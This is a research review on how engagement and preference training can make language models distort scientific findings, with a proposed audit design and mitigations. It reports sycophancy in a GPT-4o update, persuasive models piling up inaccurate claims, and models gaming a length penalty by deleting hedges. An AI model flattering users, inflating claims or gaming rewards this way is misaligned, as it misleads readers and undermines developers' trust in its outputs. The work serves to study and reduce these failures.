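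To get these figures, the researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims, then used a version with web search to score each claim from 0 to 100. They counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On 198 messages, the average scores correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. These messages all came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence of how well the method works on other models.

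### Why more information meant more errors

The instruction to use facts and evidence was also the most persuasive of the eight tested. It changed opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to shared values were less persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions.

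Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people change their minds when a model gives them many facts that seem to support its position. A model can produce such claims quickly, but it may run out of well-supported ones. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training produced 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. Participants in the most persuasive conversations therefore heard between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of roughly one, and about three times as many accurate claims.

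The errors themselves did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also had no detectable benefit after controlling for the total number of claims. The instruction to use made-up information is a weak test because it changed accuracy so little, but both results suggest that the errors were a by-product of making more claims. If so, a developer could remove them without losing much persuasive power.

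### What OpenAI said about user feedback

OpenAI has described how feedback from real users may have made ChatGPT worse. In late April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and began withdrawing the update within days because it was too flattering and agreeable. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can favour agreement, though OpenAI considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI's early assessment was that the added reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

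A made-up example shows how an added reward can do this even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward scores the careful coffee sentence 0.3 higher than the bold one, and the added reward, based on users' ratings, scores the bold one 0.5 higher. If the main reward has 90% of the weight, the careful sentence wins by 0.22. If the two rewards have equal weight, the bold sentence wins by 0.10. The bold sentence wins whenever the main reward has less than 62.5% of the weight.

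OpenAI released the new version even though some expert testers thought that it felt slightly off. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to showing what was wrong with those ratings.

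This account is weaker evidence than the experiments because the update also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI did not publish separate tests of each change. OpenAI also described a problem of agreement and flattery, not the distortion of research. But this is one of the few accounts of what happened when a company used ratings from the public as a reward in a widely used product.

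### Which mechanisms could carry over to explaining research

The experiments suggest that pleasing people could make a model less accurate in at least three ways. Each requires a different situation, as the coffee study illustrates.

| Mechanism | When it can cause errors | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference to the truth | Raters can't see the source | The model says that coffee improves memory, although the abstract reports only an association. |
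| Agreement with the user | The user states or implies a belief | A reader asks whether four cups a day are protecting their memory, and the model says yes. |
| More claims than the evidence supports | The model has room to add material | The model explains how caffeine protects brain cells, which the study did not examine. |

Indifference to the truth seems the most likely problem to carry over to popularization. The shop assistant had the facts in its prompt, just as a popularizer has the abstract, but the person judging the answer couldn't see them. Preference data for summaries could have the same weakness, especially since raters tend to miss errors in assertive answers.

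However, the customers had asked for a feature and would be disappointed that the product lacked it. Many readers have no such stake in a story about coffee, and in Bott and colleagues' experiments, caveats didn't make science news less interesting. If raters don't mind the caveat, rewarding satisfaction is unlikely to train the model to drop it. The risk of losing caveats should be greater for findings that readers hope are true, such as a benefit from a treatment they are taking.

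A model's tendency to agree with users probably matters little when someone pastes in an abstract and asks for a summary, because the user has stated no belief to agree with. It matters more in a conversation about the study. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported on an experiment in which participants preferred sycophantic models even when those models gave them bad advice. A reward based on users' ratings could therefore teach a model to confirm a reader's hopeful interpretation of a study, even if its first summary was accurate.

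The extra errors that warm models made on plain questions are harder to apply to popularization, because those questions tested recall, while a model popularizing a text is given the source. A warm model might get a medical fact wrong from memory and still copy the main result of an abstract correctly. But it could make more mistakes when it adds background from memory.

Unsupported claims are a risk mainly in longer explanations, where a model has room to add mechanisms, other studies or practical advice that wouldn't fit in a headline. If people click on short, simple headlines, a reward for clicks would favour fewer claims, and accuracy would suffer through omission instead. In the persuasion studies, models argued for a side in conversations with paid participants. A model that popularizes research has no assigned side, but it might behave as if it did if it were trained to convince readers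 that a study is important.

There are fairly strong reasons not to draw any conclusion about popularizers from these experiments. None of them compared summaries with the original papers, and neither did the experiments that trained models on votes and likes. Of the three, only the shopping experiment trained models on people's approval, and it used two small models that are now old. The warmth study did not use a reward, and the persuasion study used its reward to select replies without changing the model. For newer models, *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, a review by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), found few comparable measurements of sycophancy and related habits.

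The experiments help developers decide which errors to look for more than they help predict how often a popularizer will be wrong. A developer could miss a model's tendency to agree with what a reader hopes is true by testing only plain summaries, or miss an unsupported explanation of how something works in the next paragraph by checking only the main claim.

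## Testing whether engagement training makes a model less accurate

No published study appears to have compared how one model rewrites research before and after preference training. Part of that comparison would need no new training, because the developers of the open models OLMo and Tülu have released checkpoints, saved copies of the model from the end of each training stage. Anyone could give those copies the same abstracts and count the hedges each one drops. But these models were trained on general preference data, so a developer who wants to measure the effect of training for engagement would have to train new versions.

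### What comparisons of checkpoints have measured

Researchers have used the released checkpoints to study other behaviors. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked models yes-or-no questions about personal decisions, such as whether Luna was the better name for a cat. Models agreed more often when the user said they had chosen Luna than when the user asked neutrally, and later training widened the difference. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, the difference grew from 19 to 42 percentage points at the DPO stage.

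Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted wrong answers to which a model had given a probability of at least 95%. Five base models gave between 38 and 104 such answers to about 22,000 factual questions, while their fully trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061. In a stage-by-stage comparison of Tülu 3, fine-tuning concentrated the probability on fewer answers, and preference optimization then increased the top answer's lead over the others. These probabilities don't measure how confident the model's wording sounds, because a model can also give a very high probability to a hedging word such as "may".

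Hedging increased after preference training in one model that describes images. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after DPO on preferences supplied by another language model. Across three benchmarks, the number of hedges rose from 1,874 to 4,263. Zhou and colleagues, however, had found a shift towards emphatic wording after training on human feedback. The direction of the change may depend on who supplies the preferences, so a test of engagement training has to detect excess caution too.

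### Four versions of one model

The proposed test starts from a reference model that has been fine-tuned but has not undergone preference optimization, such as the fine-tuned checkpoint of an OLMo model. The developer trains three more versions from this reference model.

| Version | Further training |
|---|---|
| Reference | None |
| Popular science | Imitating published popular science articles |
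| Engagement | Preference optimization on readers' choices between two explanations of the same finding |
| Matched | The same, but the two explanations always make equally strong claims |

Comparing the popular-science version with the reference shows how much distortion a model learns from imitating human writers, with no audience involved. The developer can use this as a baseline for judging engagement training, since imitating popular-science articles is the obvious alternative.

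The difference between the engagement version and the reference is the total effect of engagement training, including any damage from the extra training itself. The matched version helps separate the possible causes. Its readers can still reward a good opening or a clear example, but they can never choose a bolder claim over a more careful one. If only the engagement version exaggerates, choices between bold and careful claims are probably responsible. If the matched version exaggerates just as much, the cause is something else, such as the extra training or a preference for short text. Training another version on randomly chosen winners would show whether extra training alone is enough to cause the exaggeration.

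The developer can make the matched pairs by having the reference model write several explanations of each finding, then grading them for claim strength, certainty and scope and pairing those with the same grades. The unmatched pairs should come from the same pool, and there should be as many of them. Two matched explanations can both exaggerate the finding. If the developer fine-tuned on the winners, the model would imitate the exaggeration whichever explanation won, and this would spoil the test. The risk is lower with DPO because it trains on the difference between the two explanations.

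The models being compared should differ only in their engagement training. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) set a precedent by applying DPO to fine-tuned checkpoints, including one from OLMo 2, and changing the preference data while keeping each model's training settings constant. The prompt format should also stay the same. In six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributed about a sixth of the loss in calibration to the chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The models should also use the same method to choose each word, because Belem and colleagues found that always picking the most probable next word increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%.

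### Choosing the sources and questions

The auditor needs to know how each study was done, because the right wording depends on it. About half the sources should support a definite causal claim, because otherwise a version that hedged everything would look perfect. The same reasoning applies in the reward audit.

A summary can faithfully repeat a source that overstates its own results, so it also helps to check claims against the study design. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) did this for research on the inner workings of neural networks. It rated each claim and the method behind it on the same three-step causal scale. Of 185 claims, 53.5% used wording that could suggest a stronger causal result than the method supported.

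The test should also use findings from several fields. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to grade journal articles and found that claims were weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. A test based mostly on mathematics would therefore contain few hedges for a model to drop.

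Some questions, such as "Does coffee improve memory?", should come without a source, so that the model has to answer from its own knowledge and the scorer has to compare the answer with the evidence as a whole. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) provides a five-point scale for this. A claim scores 1 if its wording allows for any evidence against it, 3 if the evidence against it is as direct and broad as the evidence for it, and 5 if the evidence never establishes it. Hedges count as part of the claim, so "coffee may help memory" could score 1 where "coffee helps memory" scores 3. An answer too vague to be wrong would also score 1, so excess caution needs a separate score.

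These questions should have the same neutral wording for every version. Parikh found that fully trained open models agreed more, by 10 to 28 points, with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" than with the same sentence ending in "right?" Their base versions showed no clear difference.

### Scoring each claim

Scorers who don't know which version of the model produced a text should grade each claim's causal strength, its certainty compared with the source, and its scope. Looking for a few strong verbs is not enough, because the more overstated claims in the machine-learning papers that James and colleagues studied contained more words such as "guaranteed" and "completely", but slightly fewer verbs such as "demonstrate".

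Averaging certainty scores over a whole text can also hide the loss of an important hedge. Shao and Sourati (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, found that averages hid the few uncertain sentences among many neutral ones, so they gave each paper the score of its least certain sentence. In a ten-sentence summary, removing one "may" would barely change the average, even if that word qualified the main finding.

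*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) provides six questions that could serve as a starting rubric for certainty. A language model wrote the questions, and a language-model judge answers each with a score from 0 (completely unfaithful) to 10 (completely faithful).

| Question, in short | Errors it looks for |
|---|---|
| Does the summary present an uncertain or conditional claim as definite? | Added certainty |
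| Does it add confidence or precision, as with "proves" or "exactly"? | Added certainty |
| Does it keep the size and wording of probabilities and frequencies? | Either direction |
| Does it drop hedges and so overstate a conclusion? | Added certainty |
| Does it credit claims to the same studies or people, without implying a wider consensus? | Changed attribution |
| Does it turn a hypothesis or preliminary finding into a fact? | Added certainty |

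Four of the six questions test only for added certainty, so a model could do well on most of the checklist by hedging everything. The auditor should also ask whether the summary adds doubts that the source does not express, and whether it reduces well-supported causal findings to associations.

The questions also overlap. "Coffee protects memory" would score badly on at least three of them because of a single missing "may", so a total score would count that error several times. Sheth and colleagues tested the six questions only as part of a set of 30. A predictor trained on all the scores classified news summaries as faithful or unfaithful with about 75% accuracy on average across eight languages, but that doesn't show how well the certainty questions work alone.

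Testers can check claims about cause and scope using the warning signs in *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that automates reviews of medical studies. These include causal verbs used for non-randomized data, claims about patients outside the group studied, and conclusions about outcomes that nobody measured. Another warning sign is a long discussion of benefits with one sentence on harms.

### Testing appeal and belief

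One group of readers should choose between explanations of the same finding written by different versions of the model. If they don't prefer the engagement version to the reference, the training has failed to make the model more engaging, and we can learn little from its errors about how appeal affects accuracy. If they like the matched version just as much as the engagement version, the developer can make explanations equally appealing without the bolder claims.

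Each person in another group should read one version and then report what they believe. The auditor could ask how likely it is that coffee caused the higher scores, what share of people would benefit, and whether the reader would now drink more coffee. The auditor could also use the five-point scale that Peters and colleagues used for how widely a claim applies. The answers show which changes in wording affect what readers believe.

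*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) instead measures behaviour, namely how much people rely on answers worded with more or less certainty. It also found differences between languages, which is a reason not to test only in English. In GPT-4o's answers, 59% of the expressions of certainty were weak in Japanese, while 80% were strong in Mandarin.

### How many items to test

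Suppose the reference raises the certainty of 20% of findings, and the developer wants to be able to detect a rise to 30%. A standard approximation for the number of items per version is:

> n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (80% power). The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 items. Detecting a rise to only 25% would take about 1,090.

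Each item should contribute one main claim, because claims from the same abstract are not independent tests. The comparison is usually more sensitive than the formula implies because all the versions rewrite the same findings. But an auditor who wants separate results for observational studies and randomized trials needs about 290 of each.

Two training runs on the same data can produce somewhat different models, so a developer who wants to judge the training method rather than one model should repeat the training several times, however many items the test has.

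### A worked result

Suppose three of the versions each rewrite the same 300 findings, with these invented results.

| | Reference | Engagement | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty raised | 60 (20%) | 105 (35%) | 66 (22%) |
| Certainty lowered | 20 (6.7%) | 15 (5%) | 20 (6.7%) |
| Changed in either direction | 80 (26.7%) | 120 (40%) | 86 (28.7%) |
| Ratio of raised to lowered | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 |

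Engagement training increased the share of findings with raised certainty by 15 points, with a margin of error from 8 to 22. The matched version's rate was 13 points lower than the engagement version's, so most of the increase probably came from readers' choices between bolder and more careful claims. The remaining 2 points could easily be chance, but their margin of error is about −5 to 9, so the developer can't conclude that matched training is harmless.

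The increase in the ratio from 3 to 7 is less reliable than it looks because it depends partly on a difference of five lowered findings. If the engagement version had lowered 20 findings instead of 15, its ratio would be 5.25.

The reference version already raised the certainty of 60 findings, more than half as many as the engagement version did. Even if the engagement version matched the reference perfectly, it would still raise the certainty of about 60 findings, and the cause would have to be earlier training or the instructions.

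### How the test can mislead

A judge model's biases can be mistaken for a difference between versions. When Belem and colleagues reversed the order of the two texts, their judge gave conflicting verdicts for 7% to 18% of the scientific rewrites, and it tended to examine the second text more thoroughly. Showing the judge every pair in both orders reduces this order bias, but it doesn't help if the judge mistakes polished style for confidence.

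That worry is realistic because training changes style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) had models continue the same human-written openings and found that post-trained models reused less wording from ordinary human text than base models did. If engagement training also changes style, the bias could affect one version more than the others. People should therefore rescore a random sample from every version without knowing which model wrote what.

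Length is harder to deal with. Shorter rewrites tend to lose hedges, so the auditor should ask every version for the same number of words. But if readers reward short explanations and the model drops hedges to shorten them, engagement training has still caused the loss. The auditor should therefore also run the test without a word limit, which is how users would prompt the model.

A version can also avoid errors by leaving out difficult claims. Suppose the engagement version omitted 100 of the 300 findings and raised the certainty of 40 of the other 200. Its error rate would be 20%, the same as the reference's, but it would have reported only 160 findings without raising their certainty, while the reference would have reported 240. The test should therefore report the share of claims each version keeps alongside its error rate.

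Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so the auditor should report raised and lowered certainty separately for each type of study. Otherwise, a version that exaggerates observational findings and understates the results of randomized trials could look accurate on average.

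## Limiting distortion through instructions, checks and training

A developer whose model distorts findings can change its instructions, check its drafts against their sources, or retrain it. Instructions and checks require few resources and don't change the model. Retraining can achieve more, but it can also replace the fault being measured with another that goes unnoticed because nobody is checking for it.

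### Asking for accuracy

Besides a plain request for a summary, Peters and Chin-Yee tried two other prompts on several of their models. The first told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, a phrase that had improved accuracy on other tasks in an earlier study. The second told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts the coders classed as generalized. They classed only 20 of the abstracts themselves as generalized.

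| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized summaries more common for every model except Claude. Across all the models, it nearly doubled the odds (odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who try not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. The request did not mention scope or tense, and few people would call a change from "was" to "is" an inaccuracy. That could explain why the summaries did not improve, but not why more of them were generalized.

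Belem and colleagues had more success with explicit instructions against distortion. They added three sentences to their prompts, one at a time, telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. The first two sentences reduced both inflation and deflation of certainty, but the models still inflated it more often than they deflated it. The third brought the ratio of inflation to deflation close to 1.

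A balanced ratio of overstated to understated certainty can hide distortion. Around 40% of the paraphrases were still distorted, with 19.4% more certain than the source and about 21% less certain. Some of this measured distortion is noise from the judge model, and some may come from the rule against copying phrases from the scientific findings. A developer can drop that rule so the model can copy hedges such as "may".

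Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that companies add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. This would almost by definition lower their count of overgeneralizations, but laypeople still apply past-tense claims quite broadly. An instruction for the coffee study could instead tell the model to name who took part, keep the words "slightly" and "may", and not turn the association into a cause. There appears to be no published test of such a detailed instruction, so the developer would have to run one.

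### Why a temperature of 0 helped in one study and hurt in the other

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of 1, the model uses the probabilities it has learned. Lower temperatures make it choose the most likely words more often, and at 0 it always chooses the most likely one.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized summary were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important work. Belem and colleagues compared 0 with 1 and found more distortion at 0, with most of the extra distortion towards more certainty.

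The studies measured different things, so both results could be right. For example, a summary can keep the past tense but lose its "may". But lowering the temperature can also make the same error either more or less common. Lowering it to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add to 1. Suppose a model can write a sentence in only two ways, with the hedge or without it. The table shows how often it would drop the hedge.

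| Temperature | Model that usually keeps the hedge | Model that usually drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 36% | 64% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0, a model produces only its likeliest wording. Peters and Chin-Yee's models were free to reuse the source's phrases, and most of the medical abstracts were in the past tense, so the faithful wording may often have been the likeliest. Belem and colleagues banned copying, which would have made the original hedge less likely. The studies also used different models. Peters and Chin-Yee's 400 summaries at temperature 0 seem to have come from their older models, because all the results they list for the newer ones come from a temperature of 0.7 or from chat websites. Neither study supports a general rule, but trying both settings on one's own material takes little effort.

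### Checking each claim against the source

Belem and colleagues suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting any that change the level of certainty, though they did not test this. *ClaimDiff-RL* describes a similar check for image descriptions. A judge model compares a new description with an existing one and lists the points on which they differ. It then checks each point against the image and records which description is wrong, the type of error and how serious it is. Three experts reviewed about 300 of the judge's labels and agreed with 87% of them.

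The judge found more errors when it could compare the model's descriptions with existing human-written ones. It found an average of 1.52 false claims and 0.80 omissions per image with the human-written descriptions, and 0.97 and 0.44 without them. This suggests that a checker needs a list of specific points to look for, and that it will miss many errors if it is asked only whether a summary is accurate overall.

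For research, the checker can draw that list from the source paper by writing down its main claims and the cause, certainty, population and effect size of each. It then compares each claim with the matching sentence in the draft on those four points. "Coffee keeps your memory sharp" would fail on all four. The model should be told what is wrong with a failed sentence and rewrite only that sentence, because each full rewrite could drop a hedge elsewhere. In the X-ray reports, repeated paraphrasing kept adding certainty.

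How much checking helps depends mainly on how many errors the checker misses. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are distorted, the checker wrongly flags 10% of the accurate ones, and a fifth of the corrected sentences still contain an error.

| Share of distorted claims the checker catches | Missed | Still wrong after rewriting | Total distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 40% | 18 | 4 | 22 |

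The outcome in the lower row is a realistic worry, since models checking policy briefs in *Sci2Pol* often passed overstated claims. Before relying on a checker, the developer should test it on summaries with deliberate errors and count how many it catches.

### Removing the hedge direction from a reward model

If the reward penalizes caution, the developer can try to edit the reward model before using it. Fein and colleagues developed a method that needs no retraining. Just before a reward model computes its score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. They collected these lists for answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and for the direct versions of the same answers. Subtracting the average of the direct lists from the average of the hedged ones gives a direction, p, which they scaled to a length of 1. They then removed that direction from every answer:

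> h′ = h − α(p · h)p

p · h measures how far the answer extends in the hedging direction, and α sets the fraction of that to remove. In a two-dimensional example with h = (3, 4) and p = (0, 1), an α of 1 gives (3, 0) and an α of 0.5 gives (3, 2).

With an α of 1, the edit reduced the penalty for hedging in all five reward models. The models still scored the direct version of an answer higher when they could distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones, but they now scored the hedged version higher when they could not. Their average accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

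The right strength is harder to find when confidence carries useful information. In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and removed the directions associated with those labels. The table shows how strongly each reward model's preferred confidence label then correlated with the correctness of its chosen answer, where higher is better.

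| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Removing the direction entirely doubled the correlation in one model but cut it by more than half in the other two, where the direction evidently also represented real differences in confidence.

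A popularizer's reward model could lose useful information in the same way. In the earlier invented audit, causal wording scored higher than cautious wording by 0.4 for the observational study and 1.0 for the randomized trial, an average of 0.7. A perfect edit would subtract 0.7 from both figures, leaving −0.3 and +0.3, so the reward would favour cautious wording for the observational study and causal wording for the trial. A clumsy edit would leave both figures near zero, and the reward for causal wording would no longer depend on how the researchers did the study. Repeating the audit after the edit would show which had happened.

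Some biases are hard to remove this way. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the preference for agreeing with users, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or making something else worse.

### Preference learning that penalizes errors

Another approach is to change the preference data. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) modified DPO so that a false answer is never preferred over a factual one. They had GPT-4o-mini label the answers in pairs from an existing preference dataset as factual or not, and added pairs with deliberate errors. When the chosen answer was false and the rejected one was factual, they swapped the two.

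They also made the training push harder on pairs in which only one answer was factual. The gap that DPO widens in favour of the chosen answer is called the margin, m. The push from each pair is proportional to:

> 1 / (1 + exp(β(m − λ)))

In ordinary DPO, λ (lambda) is 0, so the push fades as the margin grows. With a β of 0.1 and a margin of 20, it drops to 12% of its maximum. Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100 for the pairs that differed in factuality, which keeps the push above 99% of its maximum at the same margin.

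The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | Factuality-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

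Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual. The modified method did better than ordinary DPO with every model, although Gemma 2 2B was still slightly less factual than before training. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to make errors it misses. An outside test, TruthfulQA, supports the main result for the one model tried on it. Qwen2.5 14B picked the correct answer 50.0% of the time before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after the modified version.

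Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no label doesn't capture a missing caveat or a statement that is correct but misleading. GPT-4o-mini might well label "Coffee supports memory" as factual. For a popularizer, the label should record whether the main claim matches the source in strength and scope. Readers' choices would still decide between two faithful summaries, but an overstated summary could no longer beat a faithful one. The matched version in the four-version test leaves out pairs in which only one summary is faithful, whereas this method keeps them and reverses the preference when readers chose the overstated summary.

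### Rewarding what readers learn

A developer could also replace appeal with a better target. Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEGAIN*, scored science news by what readers learned from it. Readers answer six questions about a study, read an article about it, and answer the same questions again without looking back. The raw gain is the increase in the share they get right. The normalized gain divides this by the room for improvement:

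> g = (after − before) / (1 − before)

A reader who goes from 40% to 85% has a raw gain of 0.45 and a normalized gain of 0.75.

In one study, 30 students scored about 80% after reading professional news articles, 75% after abstracts and 49% after posts on X. The news articles also took the longest to read. So rewarding short, clickable text could easily reduce how much readers learn.

Testing people on thousands of training articles would cost too much, so Soós and colleagues built a simulated reader from a language model. The simulated reader writes a short memory of the article and then answers questions from that memory alone, with "I do not know" as an option. Soós and colleagues used it to select articles with a positive gain and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. They then compared this model's articles with those of a multi-step system built on the same model.

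| Measure | Multi-step system | Trained for learning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% | 0.032 |
| Raw gain | 0.446 | 0.457 | 0.695 |
| Normalized gain | 0.719 | 0.777 | 0.048 |

The effect on learning was small. The normalized gain only just reached statistical significance, and the raw gain was far from significant. But readers preferred the new model's articles in 87% of comparisons (confidence interval 79% to 92%) and rated them at least as accurate. No system in the comparison was trained on unfiltered articles, so ordinary fine-tuning may explain part of the improvement. The simulated reader was also poor at predicting which topics people would learn most about.

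Still, the experiment is encouraging, because readers strongly preferred text from a model that had not been rewarded for making its writing appealing. But Soós and colleagues warn that optimizing for correct answers could sacrifice nuance and caution. If every question about the coffee study asked what the researchers found, an article could score perfectly without its caveat. Adding a question such as "Could this study show that coffee was the cause?" would reward the model for including the caveat.

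### When fixing one bias creates another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show what can happen when a developer corrects one fault in a reward and then trains on it. They gave Llama 3.2 3B reinforcement learning with one of the Skywork reward models and subtracted a penalty for long answers:

> reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting. The table compares no penalty with the largest one.

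| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to TriviaQA, in the model's own words | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the model more confident and much less accurate. In the runs without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same as before training, so the penalty caused the changes, not reinforcement learning itself. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, didn't change either, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction worked.

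Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Length, confidence and quality are correlated, so a model that can no longer earn reward through length shifts toward other features that raise it. Deleting hedges is an obvious way to save tokens. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, so at a λ of 8, deleting it raises the reward by about 0.7, before counting the reward model's own penalty for the phrase. The experiment used one small model and tested factual questions, not summaries. But shorter rewrites of research also tend to lose hedges, so a model trained to popularize research briefly runs a similar risk.

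### Why testing the reward is not enough

An audit scores a fixed set of texts, but training leads the model to produce new ones, which depend on the reference model as well as the reward. Suppose a developer penalizes length, and the coffee summary can be shortened by cutting either an example or the caveat. Both short versions receive the same reward, and training multiplies the odds of each by 20 relative to the long version. The table shows the effect on two reference models that produce the three versions at different rates.

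| Version of the summary | First model: before / after | Second model: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% / 17% | 80% / 17% |
| Short, without the example | 18% / 75% | 2% / 8% |
| Short, without the caveat | 2% / 8% | 18% / 75% |

The reward is the same in both cases, so any audit of it would give the same result, but one trained model drops the caveat 8% of the time and the other 75%.

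Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases that have identical rewards and audit results and differ only in the reference model. After training, the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds with side effects in the second, moves the bias to another feature in the third, and overshoots in the fourth, making answers worse. A developer can't distinguish the cases using any score computed on the audit texts, even if they know the true quality of every text.

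A published correction for length bias cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of general requests. But when five corrected reward models were used to choose among answers to the same mathematics question, length was more strongly linked to reward than before in four of them. With one reward model, the accuracy of the chosen answers fell by 3.6 points. Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough to show that it had removed the bias without shifting it elsewhere.

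To test a corrected reward, the developer has to look at what a model writes under it. A short training run is enough, as is best-of-N selection, which is rejection sampling without the fine-tuning. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two reference models from different families and measuring length, confidence, agreement with the user and correctness each time. If the model is meant to popularize information, the developer also needs to count lost hedges, strengthened causal claims and overgeneralizations. The developer should also check the overall size of the rewards, because a correction that makes them larger has the same effect as lowering β. The results cover only the features being measured.

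### Penalizing excess hedging

A model can avoid overstatement by expressing doubt about every claim or leaving out difficult ones. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer factual questions with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected reward for answering is 2c − 1, so answering is better than declining only when c is above 50%. They compared this with a reward that also gave −1 for declining, under which a guess never scores lower than declining. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's average results on four sets of questions when it had documents to consult.

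| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Declining scores −1 | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Declining scores 0 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The new reward cut wrong answers by almost two thirds and raised the number of correct ones. An older method can make a model too cautious. It teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to training questions it never got right in 256 attempts. When Wei and colleagues used this method on a Qwen model without documents, correct answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8%, compared with 18.6% under their own reward.

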